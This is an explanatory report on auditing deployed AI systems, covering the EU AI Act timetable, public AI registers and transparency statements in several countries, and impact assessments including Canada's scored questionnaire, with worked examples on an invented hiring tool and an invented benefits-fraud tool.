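# Auditing deployed AI systems: public disclosure, impact assessments, compliance checks and the staff regulators need

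## What an AI audit is and who takes part

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported judgement. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort job applications, score borrowers and decide who qualifies for a benefit, but the people affected can rarely find out why a system treated them as it did. An audit lets someone with access to the records investigate. Accounting, aviation and product safety have long relied on similar examiners, who see what the public cannot and report whether an organisation keeps to its rules.

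In AI, the word "audit" has been used more loosely. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count this as an audit, although no regulator had commissioned it. Other writers use the word for a check required by law, or for a company's review of its own code. Regulators need a stricter definition because legal consequences can depend on what kind of document an organisation submits.

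### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

In an invented example, a logistics company receives 5,000 applications for warehouse jobs in a year, 3,000 from men and 2,000 from women. It has bought a hiring tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100, and its recruiters open only the CVs that score above 70. The CVs of 600 of the men (20%) and 300 of the women (15%) pass that threshold.

Working out those two rates is an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, uses that word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An evaluation can produce a number without judging whether it is good enough. Here the number would be the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group: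 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

An audit adds a standard and a judgement of how far the system meets it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking products and organisations, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. A note to the definition adds that the requirements come before the audit. The hiring tool, with its impact ratio of 0.75, would fail an audit that required a ratio of at least 0.80, a rule of thumb long familiar in American employment law, but would pass one that required the employer only to calculate and publish the ratio. An audit report that leaves out its criteria is therefore almost useless to a regulator.

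Verification is narrower and means confirming one claim, such as the seller's statement that the tool deletes names and photographs before scoring. Most audits contain several verifications and evaluations.

An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before and during use, of whom a system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The logistics company would write its own, and might ask whether the tool marks down applicants who took years off to raise children. An auditor treats the assessment as evidence to check. In the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, impact assessments and compliance audits both start at the scoping stage, before anyone has built anything, while bias audits start only in development.

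Certification is a third party's formal statement that something fulfils the requirements. Unlike an audit, which can end in a bad verdict, a certificate is issued only if the requirements are met. ISO/IEC caution that the statement does not by itself give a legal guarantee. When the seller makes the statement about its own product, the standard term is a declaration.

"Inspection" has two meanings. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it means examining an object to determine whether it conforms to requirements, using professional judgement where necessary, which is very close to an audit. In regulatory law, it usually means that officials use legal powers to enter premises, copy records and question staff. A company can refuse an audit that a business partner proposes, but not a lawful inspection.

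Definitions of "audit" vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for tests of the technology and prefers "assurance" for examining technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. In practice, the danger is that a supplier may offer a sheet of test scores as an "AI audit". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses aerospace as its standard of comparison. Aerospace auditors are independent outsiders who follow a traceable process under a recognised standard and test at the level where the fault would occur. Much of what is called AI audit lacks such conditions, including independent oversight. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with how the parts of an AI system work together; 65.5% of those proposed an audit method instead of applying one. Their search ended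 in November 2024, so the count excludes newer practice.

### What the auditor examines

In every audit, someone sets the criteria, and the auditor collects evidence and judges it against them. Audits differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (2023) separates audits of an organisation's governance, of a model, and of the applications that people build on the model. Governance audits examine processes and the other two examine performance. The paper argues that the three give effective assurance only when they are coordinated. The same division works for a hiring tool if "application" means the whole system in use: the model, the software around it, the cut-off score and the recruiters.

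| Object | Criterion | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's governance | A named manager approves every change to the cut-off score | Change log, minutes, interviews | Not met: two of five changes have no approval |
| The scoring model | Two CVs that differ only in first name get the same score | Scores for 1,000 pairs of test CVs | Met |
| The whole system in use | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 | Records of the year's 5,000 applications | Not met: 0.75 |

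The model passes the name test, but the system as a whole fails. The cause could be the cut-off, a file converter that drops text from certain CV layouts, or a model behaviour that the name test does not cover. An auditor who had looked only at the name test would have cleared the tool. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, which means taking a part for the whole and drawing the wrong conclusion.

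The error is common because most available methods target the model. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of responsible-AI measures in which more than 57% targeted the model and 3% the full system. They contrast this with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the errors it produced. Testing the software alone would not have exposed the gap in the pilots' training.

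Auditing is more complicated when a firm builds its product on another company's general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task. If the hiring tool runs on such a model, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of the tool is fully credible only when someone has audited the underlying model as well. This requirement is too strict for some criteria. An auditor can calculate the logistics company's selection rates from the company's own records without knowing anything about the model. The argument is stronger for claims about the future, such as how the tool will treat unusual CVs, or whether last year's result still holds after the model's developer updates it.

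### The parties

The auditee is the organisation whose system or conduct is under audit. It may be the provider or the deployer, and the law treats the two differently. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Ropes & Gray's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The software firm that sells the hiring tool is a provider, and the logistics company that uses the tool in its own work is a deployer. The logistics company would be both if it had commissioned a tool and put it into service under its own name. The boundary is less clear when a firm modifies a general-purpose model it has bought, because, as Davis and colleagues point out, EU law is ambiguous about how much the firm can change before it takes on new legal duties.

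Affected people, here the 5,000 applicants, have no contract with the provider and cannot see the scores. But they know things that may be missing from the auditee's files, such as which qualified candidates never got an interview, and their complaints can trigger an investigation.

Internal auditors work for the auditee. They have the easiest access but the least credibility with outsiders, partly because, as Verma and colleagues note, organisations rarely share the results. A third-party auditor is neither the auditee nor its business partner. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, even an outside consultant is doing a first-party (internal) audit if they act on the auditee's behalf and under its control. An accreditor formally attests that an auditing organisation is competent, impartial and consistent.

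The regulator enforces the law. ISO and IEC classify regulators as "second parties", along with purchasers and consumer groups, because they represent the people who use a product or are affected by it. A regulator can do its own audit or rely on the work of others, but it still makes the legal decision.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024, has the most detailed rules for such audits. It bans some uses of AI and, among those it permits, puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, along with credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

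In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before most of the duties for high-risk systems had begun. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main dates are now as follows.

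| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the practices that the original Act prohibits |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; Commission powers over providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
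| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, the logistics company's tool is not yet subject to the high-risk duties, so an authority that wants to examine it must rely on other laws, mainly those on data protection and discrimination. Some tools will stay exempt from the duties for much longer. Under the amended text, a high-risk system already on the market before its starting date becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and later copies of the same type and model share the exemption. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date for compliance. In 2029 an inspector could find similar hiring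 tools in two neighbouring firms, one subject to the high-risk duties and the other not. The date of first sale and the design history will therefore be among the first things the inspector needs to ask for.

Once the duties apply, the provider of a hiring tool must carry out its own conformity assessment to show, before the tool is sold or used, that it meets the legal requirements. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones currently involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity.

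Who supervises an AI system in the EU depends on who built the system and the model it runs on. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on the EU market, supervise most AI systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. If the software firm built its hiring tool on its own small model, the national authority supervises it. If the firm used another company's general-purpose model, the national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. If one corporate group made both the tool and the general-purpose model, the AI Office also supervises the tool's provider, but the national authority still supervises the employer that uses it. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Even where one group made both model and system, national authorities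 still supervise AI in several fields, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these changes as stronger, centralised enforcement. For hiring, enforcement is also divided. A national authority that suspects a fault in a tool under the AI Office's supervision must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for them where necessary.

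The United States has no comparable common timetable. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 can still comply. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers about its use, but it does not require an audit. Federal law covers hiring tools mainly through Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination whether a person or a program screens applicants. Federal policy on AI itself has loosened. Verma and colleagues describe the executive order of 23 January 2025, which revoked AI policies that the new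 administration saw as barriers to innovation. New York therefore requires an outside audit limited to bias, while the EU will impose a broad set of duties on hiring tools but let providers assess their own compliance.

### The order of a regulator's work

Under either kind of law, a regulator's work follows much the same order. The regulator first learns which systems are in use, because it can't audit a hiring tool it doesn't know about. It then reads the impact assessment, which should show what harm the company expected and what it did about it. If the company never considered women's selection rates, that omission is already a finding. Next, the regulator obtains the application records, the change log, and as much access to the model as the question requires. Finally, the regulator or its auditor tests the system and judges the results against the criteria.

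Enforcement follows from the judgement and may require the regulator to test again. If the logistics company responds to a bad finding by lowering its cut-off score from 70 to 60, someone has to count the men and women again, because the new ratio could be higher or lower than 0.75.

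## What organisations should publish about their AI systems

Regulators learn much of what they know about AI in their field from what organisations publish. When a benefits office enters its fraud-detection software in a public register, which lists AI systems in use with a standard set of facts about each, it tells the regulator that the software exists and makes claims that others can test. If the office writes that an investigator reads every file before contacting a claimant, an auditor can check this against the case log. Claimants can use the entry too. If the office has stated there that its software cannot stop payments, a claimant whose payment stops without warning has a strong complaint.

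### A disclosure record for one system

The record below has twelve fields. It describes a fictional scoring tool that a benefits office uses to choose which of its 60,000 housing benefit claimants to investigate.

| Field | What the public sees | What the office holds back, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing which housing-benefit claims to check for fraud or error | Nothing |
| Owner | Head of Claims Review, with email address and telephone number | Nothing |
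| Supplier | Fennick Data Ltd; no outside general-purpose model | Contract terms: regulator |
| Version | 3.2, in use since 6 January 2025 | Log of every change: regulator |
| People affected | 60,000 claimants scored each month; 3,000 investigated in 2025 | Nothing |
| Role in the decision | Ranks claims; the 250 highest each month go to an investigator; cannot stop a payment | Weight of each factor: regulator |
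| Data | Income, rent, household size, past claims; trained on investigations from 2018 to 2023 | Claim records and source code: auditor |
| Test results by group | Investigated with nothing found in 2025: 3.0% of claimants born in the country, 7.5% of those born abroad | Results for each claimant: auditor |
| Human review | An investigator reads the whole file before contacting the claimant | Case notes: auditor |
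| Appeal route | Online form or letter within 30 days; a different officer decides | Nothing |
| Incidents | May 2025: an outdated rent table raised 140 scores for nine days; staff rechecked all 140 claims | Full incident report: regulator |
| Last audit | March 2026, with the auditor's name and the criteria; two of nine criteria not met | Full audit report: regulator |

The test results by group are the most informative field and the one an office will least want to fill in. In 2025 this office investigated 1,920 of its 48,000 claimants born in the country and found fraud or error in 480 cases. It investigated 1,080 of its 12,000 claimants born abroad and found fraud or error in 180. The remaining investigations found neither, and they affected 3.0% of claimants born in the country (1,440 people) and 7.5% of those born abroad (900 people), a rate two and a half times as high. Publishing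 only the overall rate of 3.9% would have hidden this difference. The tool does not use country of birth, so an auditor would look for a proxy for it, perhaps rent or past claims.

The version number shows which release of the software those results apply to. Without it, the office could respond to any bad finding by saying that the auditor had tested an old release.

Descriptions of a tool's "role in the decision" need to be more precise than the usual phrase "human in the loop". The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) contains a workable scale. Staff may use or ignore the output of an "informative" tool. A "supervised" tool needs an employee's permission before it acts, a "monitored" tool acts unless an employee overrides it, and a "fully autonomous" tool acts alone. The difference between supervised and monitored matters most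 when overworked staff do nothing, because the monitored tool will still act.

The same list has a real entry similar to the invented one. New York's child-welfare agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year and has the staff to give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review. It picks the 3,000 with a model that ranks open cases by the likelihood of substantiated physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The entry gives the size and dates of the training data (815,284 observations from 2012 to 2022). According to the entry, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, which an auditor could check from the system's access rights. But it gives no error rates, no results by group and no way to complain.

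### What to withhold, and from whom

The public column lists what a claimant needs to recognise the system and challenge it. The regulator gets documents it has to keep and compare from year to year, such as the change log. Some material should stay on the organisation's premises, where an auditor can read it, because every extra copy of 60,000 people's financial records is another that someone can steal. Suppliers have a similar interest in limiting copies of their source code.

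Most fields in the disclosure record are unlikely to expose trade secrets, although suppliers often object that publishing them would. A competitor cannot rebuild a scoring model from its purpose, its owner's telephone number and an appeal form. The weights and code could expose trade secrets, so the record keeps both out of public view. Error rates are harder to settle, because customers would compare them and a supplier's lawyers could argue that test results are secrets too. A public body has the most leverage before it signs, so it should write the disclosure record into the contract.

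When an organisation leaves something out of what it publishes, it should say so. New York State keeps an inventory separate from New York City's, and its agencies may ask to keep a tool off the public list for privacy or safety reasons. Zou (2026) reports in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that it is unclear how many entries the state left out for those reasons, so readers cannot tell whether an unlisted system was withheld or does not exist. Police and security bodies will have some systems whose descriptions would help criminals, but they could still publish the number of withheld entries and file the full records with the regulator.

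Fraud investigators worry more about gaming. If claimants knew that a reported rent above a certain figure triggered a check, some would report a lower one, so only the regulator can see the weight of each factor in the record. Knowing only that the office looks at rent is much less useful to a cheat. The Dutch government was more secretive about SyRI, a system that linked official databases to find likely benefit fraud. It refused to disclose the risk model, saying that people could adapt their behaviour. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. An office can also reduce gaming by choosing some cases at random, say 25 of the 250 each month. It can then use the random cases to estimate how much fraud the tool misses.

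For a large public body, the staff time required is the weakest of the objections. Suppose a new entry takes two working days and a yearly update half a day. New York City's latest list has 86 tools, so writing every entry would take 172 working days, or about four-fifths of one full-time employee's year. Updating them would take 43 days a year. The group tests take more work, particularly where an organisation has never recorded the outcomes of its decisions. A small firm that rents its software could reasonably take several fields from the supplier and fill in only those about its own use.

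### Six schemes and how many comply

No existing scheme requires all twelve fields. The six schemes below differ in who must comply, and several count different things, so the numbers in the last column are not a ranking.

| Scheme | Who publishes | What an entry contains | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Purpose, short account of data and logic, market status; from public bodies, summaries of impact assessments | No entries due before 2 December 2027 |
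| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | Owner, purpose, role in the decision, data, human review, appeals, risks | 33 records by January 2025 |
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies, without a general statutory duty at the time of the count | Purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement, risks | About 5% of 433 known AI systems in 2024 |
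| US federal inventories | Most federal agencies, every year | Purpose, stage of development, likely impact; more detail for high-impact uses | More than 1,700 uses in December 2024 |
| Australian transparency statements | Most central government bodies | An overview of the body's AI use, with no list of systems | 101 statements from 173 bodies in November 2025 |
| New York City's list | City agencies, every year | Purpose, supplier, data, level of autonomy | 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025 |

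Private deployers do not have to register in the EU database, which will leave an important gap for hiring and credit. A regulator will be able to look up a CV-scoring tool and its provider, but not find out which employers use it. Police, migration and border systems go into a section closed to the public.

In Britain, the standard became mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records. American federal agencies have listed far more, but in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, whom Zou interviewed, still considers the federal process sturdier than New York State's. Federal agencies must judge whether a use could harm people's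 civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and their entries go through several stages of review.

#### Australia's transparency statements

Australia has the best-studied scheme, and the studies show how an organisation can obey a disclosure rule and still tell the public very little. Since February 2025, a government policy has required most bodies that are legally part of the central government to publish a statement on their use of AI. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, these statements should make it easy to understand how agencies use AI and what safeguards they have, and should give people a way to report concerns.

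In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) looked for the statements six months after the deadline. They found no central collection and no list of the bodies bound by the policy. They ran automated Google searches of government websites, then searched each body's own site with software and by hand. After the agency that runs the scheme shared its own list, they had 110 statements, some of them voluntary. One team member read and coded them all.

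Fourteen of the 110 bodies declared that they used no AI, and another five did not make clear whether they used it. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, although the standard requires it, and seven of them came from bodies that used AI. Eight bodies that used AI did not record whether they had appointed the accountable official required by the policy.

Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording. The Treasury, for example, ruled out any use of AI that people might deal with directly, or that might affect them significantly, "without human intervention". That could mean the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the effects are small, or that a person always intervenes. Weatherall and colleagues blame the standard for combining three questions, and want agencies to answer each separately. They found the most useful information where agencies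 described specific uses. IP Australia, the patents and trade marks office, for example, explained that members of the public deal directly with a fully automated trade mark checker.

Counts of how many bodies comply differ. The Digital Transformation Agency gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies, which they understood to be every body it considered bound by the policy, and all 92 had supposedly published statements. One was a health agency that closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it. They also identified 30 bodies that might fall under the policy but for which they could find no statement. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, noted that the agency considers some of those 30 out of scope.

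Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) reached a much lower figure in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They removed defence and intelligence bodies from the official directory and searched the websites of the remaining 173 in November 2025. They found statements for 101, or 58%. Some of the other 72 may rely on a larger body's statement, so 58% may be too low. The official 100% is harder to defend, given the defunct agency.

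Pan and colleagues also found that the median statement had 498 words and required a college reading level. Every statement discussed compliance with rules, in 8.2 passages on average, but only 41% explained what the body meant by AI. The researchers used GPT-5 to grade the statements for plain language, and none passed on simple wording. They checked its grading by hand for only ten statements, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Fifty other documents from the same government websites did only slightly better, which suggests that the problem is how officials write in general.

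The Digital Transformation Agency's web page *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, last updated on 26 March 2026, now links to the mandatory and voluntary statements in one place, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended in February. The agency warns that it does not validate the statements. A second version of the policy, in force since December 2025, also requires agencies to keep an internal register of their more significant AI uses, but they do not have to publish it. Publishing that register would give the public more information than any rewording of the statements, and agencies already have to compile it.

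#### New York City's list and the 2026 audit

New York City lists individual tools, which gives auditors much more information. Under Local Law 35, an agency must report any tool that uses AI or similar data analysis and makes, or helps to make, decisions that materially affect the public. The number of listed tools rose from 31 in 2022 to 46, 55 and then 86 in 2025. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) still gave 86 as the latest count in mid-November 2026. Fifty-eight agencies took part in the last round, and 39 of them reported no tools, including the Department of Finance, the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority.

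Some of those zeros may be right, but the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, has found reasons to doubt that the list is complete. An audit published in 2023 covered January 2019 to November 2022 and examined a sample of city agencies, including the police and the departments for child welfare, education and buildings. The auditors found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI and recommended adopting a unified framework, identifying the gaps in existing policy, and putting policies in place to close them.

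On 27 August 2026 the Comptroller published a follow-up on what the city had done by April. The Office of Technology and Innovation had partially implemented all three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had not finished the requirements for approving AI tools, the procedures for data quality, the monitoring of accuracy and bias, or the definition of acceptable use. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* adds that the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for the public's concerns, and that it relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city had also made progress, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a steering committee.

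The city's spokesperson answered that the latest list had documented a record number of tools. That does not answer the criticism, because the count would rise whether agencies were buying more AI or disclosing more of what they already had. An outside check may come from a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the City Council has ordered the administration to create. The office is meant to analyse the agencies' tools, evaluate the risks and set up a process for complaints. It was due by June 2026. When City & State reported on the audit, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further.

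### Why lists miss systems, and how to test them

New York State's first inventory, published on 30 December 2025, shows how incomplete self-reporting can be. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported anything, and they listed 19 programs in total, including Google Translate and companion robots for lonely older people. Zou compared the inventory with contract records and public announcements and found omissions. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed two tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Two agencies had contracts for Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats, but only one had reported it. The inventory also omitted chatbots run by at least seven county social services departments.

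Most of these omissions can be explained without dishonesty. The state asks agencies to report systems that "directly impact" the public, and an agency can sincerely regard software that sorts permit applications or flags cases for investigation as internal. The reporting duty should also cover contractors, yet the list omitted a subcontractor's AI software that the state's children's services agency had publicised. AI bought with grants can also be missed, because the state's criminal justice agency funds police technology in the counties without tracking whether the recipients use AI. The state's technology office had not independently validated the entries. Weatherall and colleagues point out that Australia's policy has no penalty for publishing nothing.

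A regulator should therefore test a register against a source that the reporting staff did not write. Procurement records are the obvious one, since a supplier wants to be paid even if its customer forgets to register the product. The comparison can also yield an estimate of the total. Say a register holds 50 systems, a search of contracts finds 40, and 25 appear in both. If the two sources are independent, the register contains the same share of all systems as it does of the 40 in the contracts, 25/40 or 62.5%. The estimated total is then

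50 × 40 / 25 = 80 systems,

of which the two sources together have revealed 65. The independence assumption seldom holds exactly. An office that manages its contracts carefully probably fills in its register carefully too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Contracts also miss tools that staff built themselves, free services, and AI features that arrived in an update to software the office already had.

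For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) used legislation to identify agencies that might automate decisions. It found 64 statutes that let officials do so and 23 agencies that could use those powers. In October 2025 OAIC staff searched the agencies' websites, as a member of the public might, and then looked for outside evidence such as media reports. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, and two more appeared to do so without disclosing it in the information they must publish by law. Staff found no evidence either way for the other 17 (74%). These agencies should not be counted as failing to disclose, because having a legal power does not prove that an agency uses it. The OAIC did not ask the 17 whether they automated decisions, though writing to each would have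 been the natural next step.

Such letters can uncover many unregistered systems. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit questioned 70 central government organisations, which reported using or trying out 433 AI systems. Only about one in twenty were in the public register. A survey still depends on honest answers, but an auditor's direct question, with a deadline and a named official who must sign the reply, is harder to overlook than a standing duty to report.

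Australia is also bringing disclosure into privacy law. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of decision that computer programs make with personal information, if those decisions could significantly affect people (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). The duty extends to companies, which the government's AI policy does not cover.

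### General-purpose models

Developers advertise their general-purpose models, so regulators can easily find out that these models exist. The disclosure rules for them focus on how developers made them and what dangers the models pose.

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The provider states roughly how much text, image, audio and video it used, names the large public datasets, and discloses whether it used licensed data, users' data or AI-generated data. For content collected from the web, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by volume, though small companies can list fewer. It does not have to list individual works. A newspaper can learn from the summary that the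 provider probably copied its site, but an auditor of a benefits tool will learn almost nothing about how the model treats claimants.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the risk assessments, and states how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Reports of critical safety incidents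 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential.

Neither law requires a developer to publish who has built products on its model. If a fault turns up in a general-purpose model, a regulator can trace it to a benefits office only if that office has named the model and its version in its own record.

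## Impact assessments: what they must contain and how to check them

Once a regulator has found a system in a register, it can read the system's impact assessment. The benefits office with the fraud-scoring tool would have written its assessment in 2024, before it started using the tool in January 2025. The office's figures below are again invented.

### From description to review date

The office first describes the tool and how people will use it. The tool will only rank claims, but an investigator who reads a highly ranked one may recommend stopping a payment. The description has to include the investigators because the ranking causes harm only when someone acts on it.

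The office then identifies the people affected: the claimants, the children in their households and the landlords who go unpaid if a payment stops. It also divides the claimants into groups that the tool might treat differently, such as people born abroad, people with irregular earnings and people who need help answering official letters.

Each harm on the office's list needs a likelihood and a severity rating. The office expects about 2,300 of the year's 3,000 investigations to find nothing. On a five-point scale, it rates the likelihood of such an investigation at 5 and the severity at 2, since it causes some weeks of worry and paperwork. It also expects investigators to stop about 30 payments wrongly, which it rates at 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, since a household could lose its home. Many templates multiply the two ratings, which gives both harms a score of 10. The score helps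 to sort a long list but is a poor guide to what to do. Better targeting would reduce the first harm, while the second calls for a rule that no payment stops until another officer has read the claimant's reply. The assessment should therefore show the number of people each harm is expected to affect next to its ratings.

The office then tests the tool on old claims whose outcomes it knows and counts the tool's errors for each group. Old investigations are a skewed sample because officers chose whom to investigate, so some test cases should come from random checks. The office also needs random checks as a baseline to judge whether the tool finds enough extra cases to justify the burden on claimants. If random checks find fraud or error in 8% of cases and checks on claims the tool selects find it in 22%, then 3,000 investigations a year will uncover 660 cases with the tool instead of 240.

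Every safeguard should address a listed harm and have an owner and a start date. For human oversight, the assessment should state what the investigator sees, how much time they have for each file and whether they can overrule the ranking.

Somebody with the power to refuse deployment then decides whether the remaining harm is acceptable. The options should include a smaller trial and not deploying the system. Finally, the office sets a review date and the events that would bring it forward, such as a new version or a new source of data. Another could be a rate of fruitless investigations more than 1.5 times as high in one group as in another. The office's 2025 results would have triggered an early review, because the rate was two and a half times as high for claimants born abroad.

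### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has turned much of this sequence into a scored questionnaire. Departments must complete it for any automated system that makes or supports a decision about the people they serve. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring rules. Its October 2025 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75.

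The risk points add up to the raw impact score, R. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 60 points or more, the department deducts 15% from R. Otherwise R stands. The result is the current score, S:

S = 0.85 × R if mitigation is 60 or more; S = R if it is below 60.

The department then divides S by 169, and the percentage determines the impact level.

The points come from weights attached to the answers, and the Government of Canada has published these weights with the tool's source code. One set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for an employment-insurance backlog project under an older version, shows three points for replacing a human decision and one for working in social assistance. Another older assessment, by Public Services and Procurement Canada, had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. That was enough for the deduction at the time,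 so the current score fell to 46 (45.9 before rounding), which meant Level II.

| Level | Share of maximum | Outside review | Final decision on a case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy Head, the department's top official |
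| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The duties in the table follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal that preceded the amendments of 24 June 2025. Most of these duties were already in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required the expert reviews, the human decision at Levels III and IV, and the approvals at those two levels. The proposal added approval by an Assistant Deputy Minister at the lower levels. It also provided that, from Level II up, clients refused a benefit should get an explanation of the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output.

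#### Scoring the benefits tool

Suppose the benefits office were a Canadian federal department. The maximums below are official, but the office's points are assumed, to show the arithmetic.

| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 94 |

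The office also scores 59 for mitigation, which is 78.7% of the maximum, so it gets no deduction. Its current score stays at 94, or 55.6%, which puts the tool at Level III.

The office now changes two answers to say that it will log every case in which an investigator overrides the tool and publish its procedure for testing data for bias. If these changes add three points, mitigation rises to 62 (82.7%), the current score falls to 79.9 (47.3%), and the tool drops to Level II. The office no longer needs the Deputy Head's approval, and the directive would allow it to remove the investigator from the decision. Logging overrides and publishing the procedure are improvements, but they hardly make up for no longer having a person make the decision.

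The deduction has a larger effect at higher levels. Level IV normally begins at about 128 points, but a project with strong mitigation reaches it only at a raw score of about 151. The department can earn the deduction without any points for consultation, because it needs only 60 mitigation points and the other questions are worth 65.

A department can also get a lower level by knowing less about its system, because under the instructions anyone who does not know an answer selects the option with the lowest score. If the benefits office had never examined its training data or the effects of its errors, and so scored ten fewer risk points, its original score would fall from 94 to 84 (49.7%), which is again Level II. Giving unknown answers the highest score until the department finds out would be safer.

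### Who must assess under other rules

The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to make one before they deploy most stand-alone high-risk systems. Banks that use AI to score borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also make one. Ordinary private employers are exempt, so the logistics company would not have to write one for its CV-scoring tool, even though the tool is high-risk. The company may well need a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires where the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk.

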